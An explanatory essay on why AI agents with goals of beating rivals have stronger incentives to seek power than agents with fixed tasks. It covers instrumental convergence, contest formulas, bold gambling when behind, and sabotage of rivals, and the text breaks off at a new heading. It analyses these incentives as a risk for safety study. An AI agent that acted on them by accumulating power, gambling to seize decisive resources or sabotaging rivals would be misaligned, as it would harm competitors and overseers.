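# Why goals of beating rivals strengthen an AI agent's incentive to seek power

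## Goals measured against rivals, and the argument about power

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, such as a program that trades, writes code or negotiates for a company. Since the late 2000s, researchers who study the risks of these systems have argued that a capable agent will tend to gather power whatever its goal, because money, computing capacity and access help with nearly everything. A narrower version of the argument is that an agent whose goal is to beat a rival has a stronger and longer-lasting reason to gather power than one with a fixed task, because no amount of resources is enough while the rival might still catch up.

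Suppose a trading agent is given one of three instructions for a month's work: earn 1,000 units of money, earn more than a rival trader, or make it as likely as possible that you finish the month ahead of that rival. Halfway through the month, the agent has earned 1,000 units and the rival 900.

The agent told to earn 1,000 units has finished (setting aside the complication, raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of an agent that keeps recounting paperclips it has already made). Another unit adds nothing to its goal, and how the rival does is irrelevant. The agent told to earn more than the rival is ahead, but whether it has anything left to do depends on whether the instruction meant ahead now or at the end of the month, and by any margin or by as much as possible. An agent told to maximise its chance of finishing ahead has reason to keep earning, because two weeks remain, the rival may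 do well, and a larger lead makes losing less likely. It would have the same reason to continue at 10,000 units if the rival could conceivably reach 10,001.

"Earn 1,000 units" is an absolute goal because achieving it does not depend on how well others do. The two instructions that mention the rival set relative goals, which compare the agent's result with someone else's. The instruction about likelihood sets a win-probability goal, a relative goal in which the margin of victory and the resources used to win do not matter.

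A bounded goal is one whose value cannot rise above a fixed maximum. It is easily confused with an absolute goal, which is one that isn't measured against a rival. "Earn as much as you can" is absolute but has no bound, so an agent pursuing it never finishes, even without a rival. Maximizing the probability of beating a rival is a bounded goal, because no probability exceeds 1. Comparing "earn 1,000" with "earn as much more than the rival as you can" therefore changes both whether the goal is bounded and whether it depends on a rival. The competitive case is interesting because a goal with a maximum may keep an agent as busy as a goal without one.

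### Four ways of being ahead

People often run together four different relative goals:

- **Difference:** the agent's total minus the rival's.
- **Ratio:** the agent's total divided by the rival's.
- **Rank:** the agent's place in the order, whatever the gaps.
- **Probability of victory:** the chance that the agent holds first place when the comparison falls due.

They differ in simple cases. Suppose the agent earns nothing more after the position shown, and the rival adds between 0 and 250 units, with every amount equally likely.

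| Position | Agent | Rival | Difference | Ratio | Rank now | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the month | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 1.11 | first | 40% |
| Each has earned 1,000 more | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 1.05 | first | 40% |
| Each has doubled its total | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 1.11 | first | 80% |
| Agent alone has earned 100 more | 1,100 | 900 | 200 | 1.22 | first | 80% |
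| Agent alone has earned 400 more | 1,400 | 900 | 500 | 1.56 | first | 100% |

An agent that cares only about its current rank has no preference among these rows. An agent that cares about the ratio is worse off when both traders earn another 1,000, even though its lead in units is unchanged. Only the last row distinguishes the goal of maximizing the chance of victory from the goal of maximizing the difference, because beyond a lead of 250 units the chance of victory cannot rise any further, while the difference can grow without limit.

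The choice between these measures also changes what happens when several parties compete. The standard tool for analysing such competition is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing its own choice alone. *Cardinal Sins?*, an economics paper on conspicuous consumption, models people who compare amounts instead of ranks. In equilibrium they mostly consume more than they would if they didn't care about status. But the remedy differs from the one for rank-based competition, because the allocation that maximises total welfare can leave the rich worse off than they were under unregulated competition. Predicting the effects of a relative goal therefore requires knowing which comparison the agent makes.

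### Means that serve most goals

The argument about power and competition joins two lines of thought that grew up separately, one about artificial agents and one about people.

The argument about artificial agents starts from resources, meaning anything an agent can use to pursue a goal, such as money, computing power, information or access. Resources have instrumental value because they help an agent achieve something else. Building on this, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These drives include self-protection and acquiring resources.

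Omohundro's standard example was a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot is rewarded for winning as many games as possible against good players. More computation would help it, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The opponents barely matter to this argument, since *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for a robot that merely aims to play good chess. Competition matters elsewhere in Omohundro's account, where an agent that acquires resources early also keeps others from using them. He treats this as an extra benefit of speed and does not develop it into a claim about competitive goals.

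Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes his definition: a convergent instrumental goal is one that, if attained, would make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". A final goal is something the agent values for its own sake. Tarsney points out that power plays little explicit role in Omohundro's or Bostrom's early papers. Later writers grouped survival, resources and information under the heading of power, and some proved theorems about power-seeking in particular formal models.

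Power, in the plain sense, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Tarsney defines it more exactly as the ability to influence the probabilities of different outcomes, so an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Power in this sense does not require rivals, so an agent alone on a planet could have a great deal of it.

### Goods that not everyone can have

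The argument about people is much older. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He traced this desire to insecurity rather than mainly to greed, writing that even a man who might be content with moderate power cannot secure the means he already has without acquiring more. In the chapters excerpted in *Hobbes on Power*, he adds that some people enjoy conquest beyond what their safety requires, and that their neighbours, who would gladly live "within modest bounds", cannot survive for long by defence alone.

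Hobbes lists three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes men invade for gain; diffidence (distrust), for safety; and glory, for reputation. Only glory is clearly a relative goal. The diffident man wants a secure life, which is an absolute goal, and he accumulates power because his neighbours are dangerous. Absolute goals in a threatening environment can therefore produce much of the same behaviour as relative ones. The remaining question is whether a goal of beating others adds a further incentive to accumulate power.

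Hobbes also tried out a comparative definition of power itself, as "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, illustrates this with two people racing for an apple, where the slower runner's speed gets them nothing. But Field finds that Hobbes's early writings mostly use "power" to mean capacity alone, and use the comparison to explain what that capacity achieves. This usage is more convenient because it lets us say that an agent's power has grown while its prospects against a rival have not improved.

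The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. Others have since used the term in different senses, which *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) distinguishes. On Tyssedal's reading, Hirsch meant scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as Old Master paintings or leadership jobs. The economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of their kind. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use it for goods whose value to their owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution. Education is one of their examples, because its worth in the job market depends on how much other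 applicants have.

Both senses apply in a contest. First place is a positional good in Hirsch's sense, because there is only one. The resources used to reach it are positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense, because what a contestant can achieve with them depends on how much the rival has. Tyssedal describes this relation: if three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three applicants with the highest-ranked qualifications, and raising everyone's qualifications does not create a fourth job. People spend longer in education to reach jobs that used to require less. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) describes "expenditure arms races" over such goods and attributes them to people caring more about relative consumption in some areas of life than in others.

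### The argument in steps

Put the two lines together and replace the job applicant with an AI agent that has a win-probability goal. The argument then runs as follows:

1. More resources always raise the agent's chance of winning.
2. The chance never reaches certainty.
3. A rival's loss counts as a gain for the agent.
4. Rivals respond in kind, by gathering resources and weakening the agent where they can.
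5. Therefore acquiring resources never loses its value for the agent.

The claim that more resources always help is mathematical. Given a formula that links resources to the chance of winning, one can check whether the chance keeps rising as resources grow. Whether a real contest follows that formula is an empirical question. The claim that an agent can never be certain of winning is about the environment. In the table above, a lead of 250 units guaranteed a win only because the rival could earn no more than that.

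Whether a rival's loss counts as a gain for an agent depends on the agent's goal. It doesn't for an agent told to earn 1,000 units. It does for an agent that values the difference or ratio between its own total and the rival's. It also does for an agent that values its probability of winning, whenever the loss makes the rival less likely to come out ahead.

The claim that rivals respond in kind is also about the environment, specifically the other agents in it. Suppose two evenly matched contestants can each choose whether to gather more resources. If neither does, each wins half the time. If only one does, it wins 80% of the time. If both do, each again wins half the time. Gathering is therefore the better choice whatever the other does, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to gather, even though neither is then more likely to win than if neither had gathered.

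The steps are not fully independent. The mathematical claim, taken literally, is that every extra unit raises the chance of winning. This implies that no finite stock can make winning certain, because a chance of 100% could not rise any further with the next unit. But certainty can be out of reach even if extra units stop helping, since the chance might stall at 90% however many the agent added.

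Taken literally, the mathematical claim also yields the conclusion without the claims about rivals, but the conclusion is weak. Successive purchases cannot raise the agent's chance of success by more than 1 in total, so in a long enough series the gains must shrink towards nothing, and "never loses its value" is compatible with a value too small to matter. The claims about rivals strengthen the conclusion. When a rival builds up its own stock, it lowers the agent's chance, which can make the next purchase worth more again. And if damage to the rival counts as progress, the agent has a second way to use what it gathers.

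Even if the conclusion is entirely correct, it is about what is worth having, which isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes this distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, he observes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the odds of failure. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery.

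A win-probability goal narrows this gap because it excludes most of the usual drawbacks of seeking power. Money and effort matter only through their effect on the chance of victory. The remaining drawbacks are time taken from better moves, the risk that an attempt fails, and the hostility that a grab for resources may provoke, all of which lower that chance.

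## What one more unit of resources adds to the chance of winning

Whether more resources always raise the chance of winning depends on the formula that links the two, which economists call a contest success function. It calculates each side's probability of winning from what each side commits to the contest. This "effort", as economists usually call it, may be money, labour or troops. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions* (2012), compare the formula to the production functions that relate a factory's output to its inputs. It differs in that its output is a probability, which rises with a side's own effort and falls with its rivals'.

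### Three formulas

The most widely used formula for the chance of winning comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In a Tullock contest, each side's chance is its effort raised to a power r, divided by the sum of the same term for every side. If two contestants commit efforts x and y, the first wins with probability xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ). When r = 1, this is the first contestant's share of the total effort, as in a raffle where holding 90 of the 100 tickets gives a 90% chance.

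Suppose the rival holds 10 units. The table shows how many units an agent needs for each chance of winning, under this formula and two others explained below.

| Chance of winning | Tullock, r = 1 | Tullock, r = 2 | Logistic, k = 0.04 | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 30 | 65 | just over 10 |
| 99% | 990 | 99 | 125 | just over 10 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 316 | 183 | just over 10 |

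With r = 1, going from 90% to 99% takes 900 more units, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 9,000. Each further nine takes about ten times as many units as the one before. Differentiating the formula gives the value of a single extra unit, y / (x + y)². For an agent level with its rival at 10 units, one more unit adds about 2.5 percentage points. At 90 units it adds 0.1 points, at 990 units 0.001, and at 9,990 units 0.00001. The gain is always positive, but it shrinks a hundredfold each time the combined total grows tenfold.

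The power r measures how reliably the better-resourced side wins. When r is near zero, the result is close to a coin toss whatever each side commits. With r = 2, each further nine in the chance of winning, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes only about three times as many resources as the last. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that when r is greater than 1, each early unit adds more to the chance of winning than the one before, up to a point that always falls short of the rival's effort. With r = 2, that point is 58% of the rival's effort, where the chance of winning is 25%.

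Hirshleifer criticized formulas based on the ratio of efforts because they imply that a side committing nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. He also argued that they misplace the largest gains in warfare, where an army gains most by going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. He proposed a logistic curve that depends on the difference between the two efforts. A side's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(k(y − x))), where x is its own effort, y is its opponent's, and the constant k sets how much each unit of lead matters.

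Under the logistic formula, every tenfold improvement in the odds takes the same amount of additional resources, 2.3/k units. With k = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer plots, that is about 58 units, whether from 1:1 to 10:1 or from 1,000:1 to 10,000:1. At that value of k, an agent with no resources still has a 40% chance against a rival with 10 units.

At large leads, the incentive to accumulate is stronger in the Tullock contest than in the logistic contest, even though cutting the chance of losing tenfold takes fewer extra units in the logistic one. An agent with 990 units against 10 still loses 1% of the time in the Tullock contest with r = 1, but only about once in a hundred quadrillion in the logistic contest. The next unit helps in both cases, but in the logistic contest the chance of losing is already so close to zero that the gain is too small to notice.

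In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid and the highest bid wins for certain. This auction is the limit of the Tullock contest as r grows without bound. Against a bid of 10, a bid of 10.01 wins as surely as a bid of 10,000, so more resources do not always help. Once an agent has slightly more than the most its rival could bid, further resources do not raise its chance of winning. If bids are secret, the agent may want enough to exceed the rival's entire budget, which could be large.

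These formulas differ in how they treat luck. Jia and colleagues show how each can arise when a contestant's performance combines effort with luck and the better performance wins. If luck is added to effort, one kind of random variation gives the logistic curve, and the bell curve gives a similar curve called the probit. If luck multiplies effort, another kind of variation gives the Tullock contest with r = 1. Without luck, the contest is an all-pay auction. In all the formulas where a win is never certain, luck has no upper limit. Where luck is limited, as for the trader whose rival could add at most 250 units, a large enough finite lead guarantees a win. So the claim that more resources always help amounts to a claim that upsets remain possible at any lead, and its practical importance depends on how quickly upsets become rare as the lead grows.

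### Which contests follow which formula

Bitcoin mining closely matches the Tullock contest with r = 1. Miners use computing power to race to solve a puzzle, and the first to solve it takes the reward, so a miner's chance of winning is its share of the total computing power. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the standard model of mining. Some research contests have the same structure. Jia and colleagues recount a result by the economists Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe about firms that each pay for independent trials, with the best idea winning a patent. Each trial has the same chance of producing the best idea, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the trials. The same would be true of two software agents that spend computing power on independent attempts at a problem, if the best attempt wins. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*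 (2026) suggests the r = 1 formula for electronic warfare, where the success of a countermeasure against jamming depends on relative investment but any single engagement could go either way.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply to battles under idealised conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the logistic form would fit better where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner tires. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) models the chance of winning at Go as a logistic function of the lead in points. In this model, the curve steepens as the result becomes settled, so a game that starts as a noisy contest ends as something like an all-pay auction, in which a single point takes the chance of winning from about 0 to about 1.

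Economists have modeled lobbying, patent races and political campaigns as all-pay auctions. They have also modeled patent races and campaigns as Tullock contests, so the type of activity doesn't determine which formula applies. The formula can depend on small details, such as what the contestants know. In one model of a trial that Jia and colleagues describe, the ratio of the two sides' evidence decides the case with certainty if both sides know the judge's starting opinion and standard of proof. If they are unsure of the judge's starting opinion, the trial becomes a Tullock contest.

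A rough way to tell the two formulas apart is to see how the chances change when everyone grows. Multiplying all efforts by the same factor leaves the chances in a Tullock contest unchanged, which He and colleagues list among the three conditions that single out the formula. In a logistic contest, the chances stay the same when the same amount is added to all efforts. If the two traders with 1,000 and 900 units each earn another 1,000, the leader's chance falls from 52.6% to 51.3% under the Tullock formula with r = 1, but doesn't change under the logistic one.

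Jia and colleagues report that the Tullock, logistic and probit forms are practically indistinguishable with the data available. A study of the 1986 National League baseball season, for instance, found little difference between the logistic and the probit. This is a serious problem for the argument about power, because the formulas differ most when one side is far ahead, and no baseball team has a hundred times its opponent's resources. Any claim about the value of the ten-thousandth unit therefore extrapolates from contests between much closer rivals.

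### When another unit is not worth its price

"Never worthless" is a much weaker claim than "always worth its cost". Suppose winning is worth V to an agent, each unit of resources costs c, and the rival commits y. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, an agent that buys x units expects to gain V·x/(x + y) − c·x. One more unit brings in V·y/(x + y)² and costs c. The agent does best by buying until these are equal, which happens at

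x = √(Vy/c) − y.

If the prize is worth 1,000, each unit costs 1 and the rival holds 10 units, the agent does best by buying √10,000 − 10 = 90 units. It then has a 90% chance of winning and an expected profit of 810. Buying 990 units would raise its chance to 99% but reduce its expected profit to zero. With 9,990 units, it would have a 99.9% chance of winning and an expected loss of 8,991.

Because of the square root, the stopping point responds slowly to the stakes. For 990 units to be the best choice, the prize would have to be a hundred times larger or the price a hundred times lower. The stopping point responds even less in the logistic contest. Hirshleifer showed that the best effort there, as long as competing is worthwhile at all, is the rival's effort plus a lead that doesn't depend on the rival's effort. With k = 0.04 and a prize of 1,000, that lead is about 91 units, for a total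 of 101. Multiplying the prize by a hundred raises the total only to about 217.

So an agent that weighs what it gives up to gain resources stops acquiring them, even though the next unit would still help it win. An agent would acquire resources without limit only under some further condition, such as when it gives up nothing to get them, when it doesn't care what it gives up, or when its rival keeps growing.

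When resources are free, c is zero and the formula gives no point at which the agent stops acquiring them. c includes only the costs that the agent's goal counts. If the operator pays for electricity and computing time and the agent's goal ignores the bill, c is zero for those resources.

An agent whose only goal is to maximize its chance of winning places no value on saving resources. If it had a budget it could use for nothing else, it would spend all of it, whether the last unit raised that chance by 2 percentage points or 0.00001.

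When a rival grows, the leading agent gains more from its next unit. With 90 units against 10, one more adds 0.10 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning, but if the rival doubles its stock to 20, one more adds 0.17. Extra effort by the leader, by contrast, reduces what the trailing side gains from its own next unit. Sorokin and Matros (2026) prove this in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* for every Tullock contest, whatever the value of r. They call the effect suppression and argue that it results from the Tullock formula and isn't a law of competition. When a leading firm's research leaks to its imitators, for example, its spending can make theirs more effective.

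As its rival grows, an agent that counts costs accumulates more resources only up to a point. With a prize of 1,000 and a unit cost of 1, its best response is 90 units against a rival's 10 and 160 against 40. It peaks at 250 against 250, then falls to 160 against 640 and to zero against 1,000, where competing would cost the agent more than it could expect to gain. In the logistic contest, the agent keeps a fixed lead as the rival grows, then at some point drops abruptly to zero. A growing rival therefore produces unlimited accumulation only if the prize grows too or if the agent doesn't count costs, as when it cares only about winning. These results take the rival's resources as given, and what both sides spend when each adjusts to the other has to be calculated separately.

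### Small margins in Go

An agent that aims to win by as much as possible values every unit of lead equally, whereas an agent that aims to maximise its chance of winning values each extra unit less as its lead grows. If acquiring more resources carries no risk and neither agent counts any other drawback, both keep accumulating and their behaviour looks the same. Their behaviour differs once a larger lead comes with a larger risk of losing.

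In May 2017, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo showed this in public when it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explaining afterwards that AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, so at each decision it would take "what it thinks is the most certain path to victory". Andy Okun, who reported from the event, relayed professional players' suggestion that AlphaGo tended to play slowly when ahead, so a version that started with a three-stone advantage might give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up.

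Territory is the closest thing in Go to wealth, and AlphaGo accepted less of it than it could have taken. This suggests that a win-probability goal doesn't necessarily make an agent grab everything within reach. The goal favours whatever makes defeat less likely, and an agent may give up a surplus to get it. But a safe win in Go requires unusually little surplus. The rules fix the end of the game and the way of counting, so a half-point lead can be completely secure. In a market or a war, staying safely ahead may require a much larger lead.

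Imprecise estimates could also explain AlphaGo's slack play. When the chance of winning is already close to 100%, good and mediocre moves have almost the same estimated value, and a program with imperfect estimates can't reliably tell them apart. Morandin and colleagues complained that programs of this kind choose suboptimal moves when ahead and play handicap games badly. They let their program evaluate positions as if it were giving away extra points when ahead, or receiving them when behind. This moves the estimated chance away from 0 and 1, which makes differences between moves easier to see. The same difficulty would affect any agent that estimates its own chances. At 9,990 units against 10, the next unit adds one part in ten million to the chance of winning, which is far smaller than any plausible error in the estimate. An agent might well not act on this incentive, even though it exists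 mathematically.

Morandin and colleagues explain that rewarding the program for its margin leads to weaker play, because a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. Suppose a move leads to a loss by 2 points 80% of the time and a win by 40 points the rest of the time. Its expected margin is plus 6.4 points, so a program rewarded for margin would prefer it to a certain win by half a point. Such positions do occur. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) notes that a player who will probably lose narrowly may still have a small chance of capturing a large group, so the expected score can favor one player while the other is more likely to win.

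KataGo, a later program introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), combines the two goals. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the program also gets a small bonus or penalty based on how its score compares with the score it currently expects. The bonus levels off for large differences and, for most of KataGo's main training run, could never exceed 0.4. On a full-size board, finishing 19 points better than expected was worth 0.2, while turning a loss into a win was worth 2. The program therefore had an incentive to collect extra points in a won game, but little incentive to chase unlikely large gains. The developers added the score bonus so that KataGo would keep trying to increase its lead, which they said would make it more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps.

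### Gambling from behind

An agent that maximises its chance of winning plays safe when it is ahead but may gamble when it is behind. If a cautious move is certain to lose by 2 points, and a reckless one wins 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 40, the reckless move is better because the size of the defeat doesn't matter to the agent.

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the classic case in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). A gambler has 100 units, needs 200, and can only bet on red at an American roulette wheel, which wins 18 times in 38. Staking everything on one spin succeeds 47% of the time. Betting one unit at a time until reaching 200 or going broke succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, because the house has an advantage on every spin and small bets require many more spins. The best strategy, which they called bold play, is to stake everything at each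 turn, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

The result depends on the odds being unfavourable. If each bet won 51% of the time, betting one unit at a time would succeed about 98% of the time, while a single large bet would succeed only 51% of the time. An agent that is behind but has good opportunities and plenty of time should therefore be patient. Gambling becomes attractive when it is short of either.

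*Reaching goals by a deadline* (Browne, 1999) considers an investor who wants the greatest possible chance of having a given amount of wealth on a given date. With a single stock whose average growth and volatility stay constant, the best policy leaves the investor with either exactly the target or nothing. It is equivalent to buying a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the stock finishes above a certain price and nothing otherwise.

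This equivalence lets us calculate how much risk the investor takes. Assume a year remains, the interest rate is zero and the stock's volatility is 20% a year. An investor with 99% of the target puts about 13% of its wealth into the stock, and one with 90% puts in nearly all of its wealth. One with half the target borrows to hold stock worth about four times its wealth. Browne found that these amounts don't depend on the stock's expected growth, so they differ here only because the investors are at different distances from the target.

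The pattern changes when there is no deadline. In *Beating a moving target*, Browne (1999) considers a fund manager who gets a bonus for beating a benchmark, such as a stock index, by a set percentage and loses the job for falling a set percentage below it. To maximise the chance of getting the bonus before losing the job, the manager keeps the same proportion of wealth in each asset at all times, whether ahead or behind. Some investors dislike such policies because they feel their standing should matter. In *Risk-Constrained Dynamic Active Portfolio Management*, Browne also takes into account how long success takes. Under the resulting policy, the manager holds proportionally less in risky assets as the fund's wealth grows relative to the benchmark.

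Unlike a benchmark, a rival can react to what the investor does. *Stochastic Differential Portfolio Games* analyses two investors who each try to maximise the probability of beating the other's return, and finds that the problem is trivial if their opportunities are perfectly correlated. In the extreme case where both can buy exactly the same assets, the leader can keep its lead by copying every trade the follower makes. The follower needs a gamble that the leader can't copy to have a chance of catching up.

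Gallow gave the likelihood of failure as a reason not to try to become a billionaire, but it wouldn't deter an agent that cares only about winning, is far behind and has little time left, since that agent will probably lose anyway. For that agent, a 5% chance of seizing a decisive amount of resources is better than a 1% chance of winning by ordinary means. If it had a comfortable lead, it would turn that gamble down.

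## Why weakening a rival counts as progress

An agent can raise its chance of winning by reducing its rival's resources as well as by adding to its own. In a Tullock contest, the side that is ahead gains more from destroying one unit of its rival's resources than from gaining one unit of its own.

When r = 1 and an agent has x units against a rival's y, adding one unit of its own raises its chance of winning by about y / (x + y)², while removing one of the rival's raises it by about x / (x + y)². Removing a unit therefore helps x/y times as much as adding one. For an agent with 90 units against 10, removal helps nine times as much, and for the side with 10 units, one ninth as much. This ratio is the same for every exponent r, because r changes both gains by the same factor.

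This is because each side's chance of winning a Tullock contest depends only on the ratio between the two stocks. One unit is a tenth of the weaker side's stock but only a ninetieth of the stronger side's. The table shows the agent's chance of winning after each kind of change, with r = 1.

| Agent against rival | Chance at the start | Agent adds one unit | Rival loses one unit | Agent takes one unit from the rival |
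|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 90 | 10% | 10.89% | 10.10% | 11% |
| 50 against 50 | 50% | 50.50% | 50.51% | 51% |
| 90 against 10 | 90% | 90.10% | 90.91% | 91% |
| 990 against 10 | 99% | 99.001% | 99.099% | 99.1% |

An agent gets diminishing returns from growth but increasing returns from destroying a rival's resources, because each unit the rival loses is a larger share of what it has left. Suppose an agent has 90 units, its rival has 10, and the agent can either gain nine more units or destroy nine of the rival's. Growth would raise its chance of winning from 90% to 90.8%, while destruction would raise it to 98.9%. Destroying the rival's last unit as well would make the agent certain to win, which no amount of growth could do.

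In a logistic contest, only the difference between the two stocks matters, so an agent improves its chance of winning equally by adding a unit of its own or removing one of its rival's. With k = 0.04, an agent with 90 units against 10 wins 96.1% of the time. Destroying everything the rival has raises that to 97.3%, and so would ten more units of its own. The available data give little basis for choosing between this formula and the other one, so the other formula's ninefold advantage for destruction is much less certain than the claim that destruction helps at all.

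Suppose an agent with x units faces a rival with y units in a Tullock contest. Sabotage is the better use of the agent's budget if destroying a unit costs less than x/y times as much as acquiring one. This condition is easier to meet for the side that is ahead, but some kinds of harm grow with the size of the target. A stolen customer list, for example, may cost a large firm far more than a small one. An act that destroys a tenth of whatever the rival has is worth about the same to either side. If the sides have 90 and 10 units, it raises the larger side's chance of winning from 90% to 90.9%, or the smaller side's from 10% to 11%.

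### Sabotage in firms, laboratories and sport

*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as deliberately using one's own resources to damage a rival's chance of winning. It distinguishes sabotage from nastiness, which is destroying things for pleasure, and from punishing someone who has broken a norm. A saboteur needs no ill will, because the contestants' chances of winning add up to 1, so any chance the victim loses goes to somebody else.

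Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, applied the idea to firms that reward employees for outperforming their colleagues. A larger gap between winners' and losers' pay gives employees more reason to work hard but also more reason to hinder each other. Lazear concluded that firms benefit from narrowing the gap somewhat among employees who compete directly. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, points out that this benefit is hard to explain in a model without sabotage, where a bigger prize produces more work.

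Amegashie also describes a simple version of such a model. Each worker's output is their own effort, minus the rival's sabotage, plus luck, and the worker with the higher output wins. A unit of sabotage is as burdensome to the worker as a unit of effort. Two identical workers then put in the same total of effort and sabotage as they would put into effort alone if sabotage were impossible, so every unit of sabotage replaces a unit of useful work. The model doesn't determine how they divide the total, because effort and sabotage are equally effective here, as in the logistic contest.

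How contestants divide their effort between production and sabotage can also depend on the size of the prize. In another of Amegashie's models, where sabotage makes effort harder for the rival, contestants don't sabotage each other when the prize is small. Above a certain prize, productive effort stops growing and all further effort goes into sabotage. In most other models, including Lazear's, productive effort and sabotage both keep rising with the prize.

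In the laboratory experiments in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011), participants worked harder and sabotaged each other more when the gap between winners' and losers' pay was larger. They sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage". In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010), participants did clerical work and assessed each other's output, so they could hurt competitors by marking their work down. Competing for a prize increased effort only when participants could not do this.

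An experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval, described by Chowdhury and Gürtler, comes closer to testing a pure rank goal. Participants received a fixed wage regardless of performance, but learned how they ranked. Some could pay to impair others' performance, and they did so even though a higher rank earned them no extra money.

There is little evidence of sabotage from outside the laboratory because saboteurs hide what they do. Drago and Garvey surveyed Australian employees and found that those with strong promotion incentives were absent less but also less likely to cooperate (reported in Lazear and Shaw, *Personnel Economics*, 2007). Withholding help is a mild form of sabotage at most. Most of the other field evidence comes from sport, where officials record fouls.

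In judo, referees penalize fighters who break up an opponent's attack by unsporting means. A rule change in 2009 let each fighter do this once without a penalty. *Sabotage in tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) studied 1,422 world championship fights and found that fighters used these tactics much more often after the change. Weaker fighters used them more, and stronger fighters were more often the targets.

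This is the opposite of what the Tullock calculation suggests if sabotage removes a fixed number of units. But breaking up an attack cancels the whole attack, however good it was, so a strong opponent loses more. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe another explanation, that less able contestants gain less from productive effort and so turn to sabotage instead. Deutscher and colleagues tested this explanation on German football matches.

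Brown and Chowdhury examined 9,646 British horse races from 2010, a year in which stewards considered 2,564 alleged cases of interference and upheld 847. Jockeys were substantially more likely to interfere with other horses in handicap races, where the better horses carry extra weight to make the race closer. The Tullock formula gives a similar pattern if sabotage destroys a fixed share of a rival's performance, because the sabotage then raises the chance of winning most when the two sides are level. Cutting a rival's performance by a tenth adds 2.6 percentage points to that chance when the sides are equal, but only 0.9 when the saboteur leads by 90 to 10.

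Spanish football increased the reward for a win from two league points to three in 1995. Two studies that Chowdhury and Gürtler review found that teams committed more fouls afterwards and that teams in the lead became more likely to have a player sent off. The increase in fouls fits the theory's prediction that sabotage rises when winning is worth more, though fouls are a rough measure of sabotage because tired or clumsy players commit them too.

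### Sharing the benefit among many rivals

When there are several rivals, a saboteur bears the whole burden of an attack but shares the benefit with everyone except the victim. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concluded that sabotage is therefore a "small number" phenomenon. Under the Tullock formula with r = 1, if eleven contestants have equal resources and one destroys a unit of another's, the other ten split the victim's lost chance of winning equally, so the saboteur gains a tenth of it. It would have gained ten times as much by adding a unit to its own stock.

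This calculation depends on the agent's share of all resources and not directly on how many rivals it has. Against rivals who hold Y units between them, an agent with x units gains x/Y times as much from destroying a unit as from adding one. That ratio is nine for an agent with 900 units facing ten rivals with 10 units each, and also for an agent with 90 units facing a single rival with 10. Having many contestants protects them from each other when they are roughly equal, but protects them much less from an agent that already holds most of the resources.

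A saboteur with several rivals also has to choose a target. If the best performance wins and one rival is clearly stronger than the others, attacking anyone else is pointless. In three-person laboratory contests, Gürtler and colleagues found that whoever led before the final round suffered more sabotage, and that participants worked less early on when they expected this. The target changes if everyone except the last-placed contestant wins a prize, because each contestant then needs only one other to do worse. Hsueh likewise finds in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* that offering several prizes can redirect sabotage towards weaker opponents. An AI agent told not to finish last may therefore be most dangerous to its weakest rival.

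Having more rivals dilutes the benefit of sabotage only if each attack harms just one of them. In a 2008 experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, each act of sabotage lowered the output of all the saboteur's opponents, and the number of contestants did not affect the amount of sabotage.

### Raising rivals' costs

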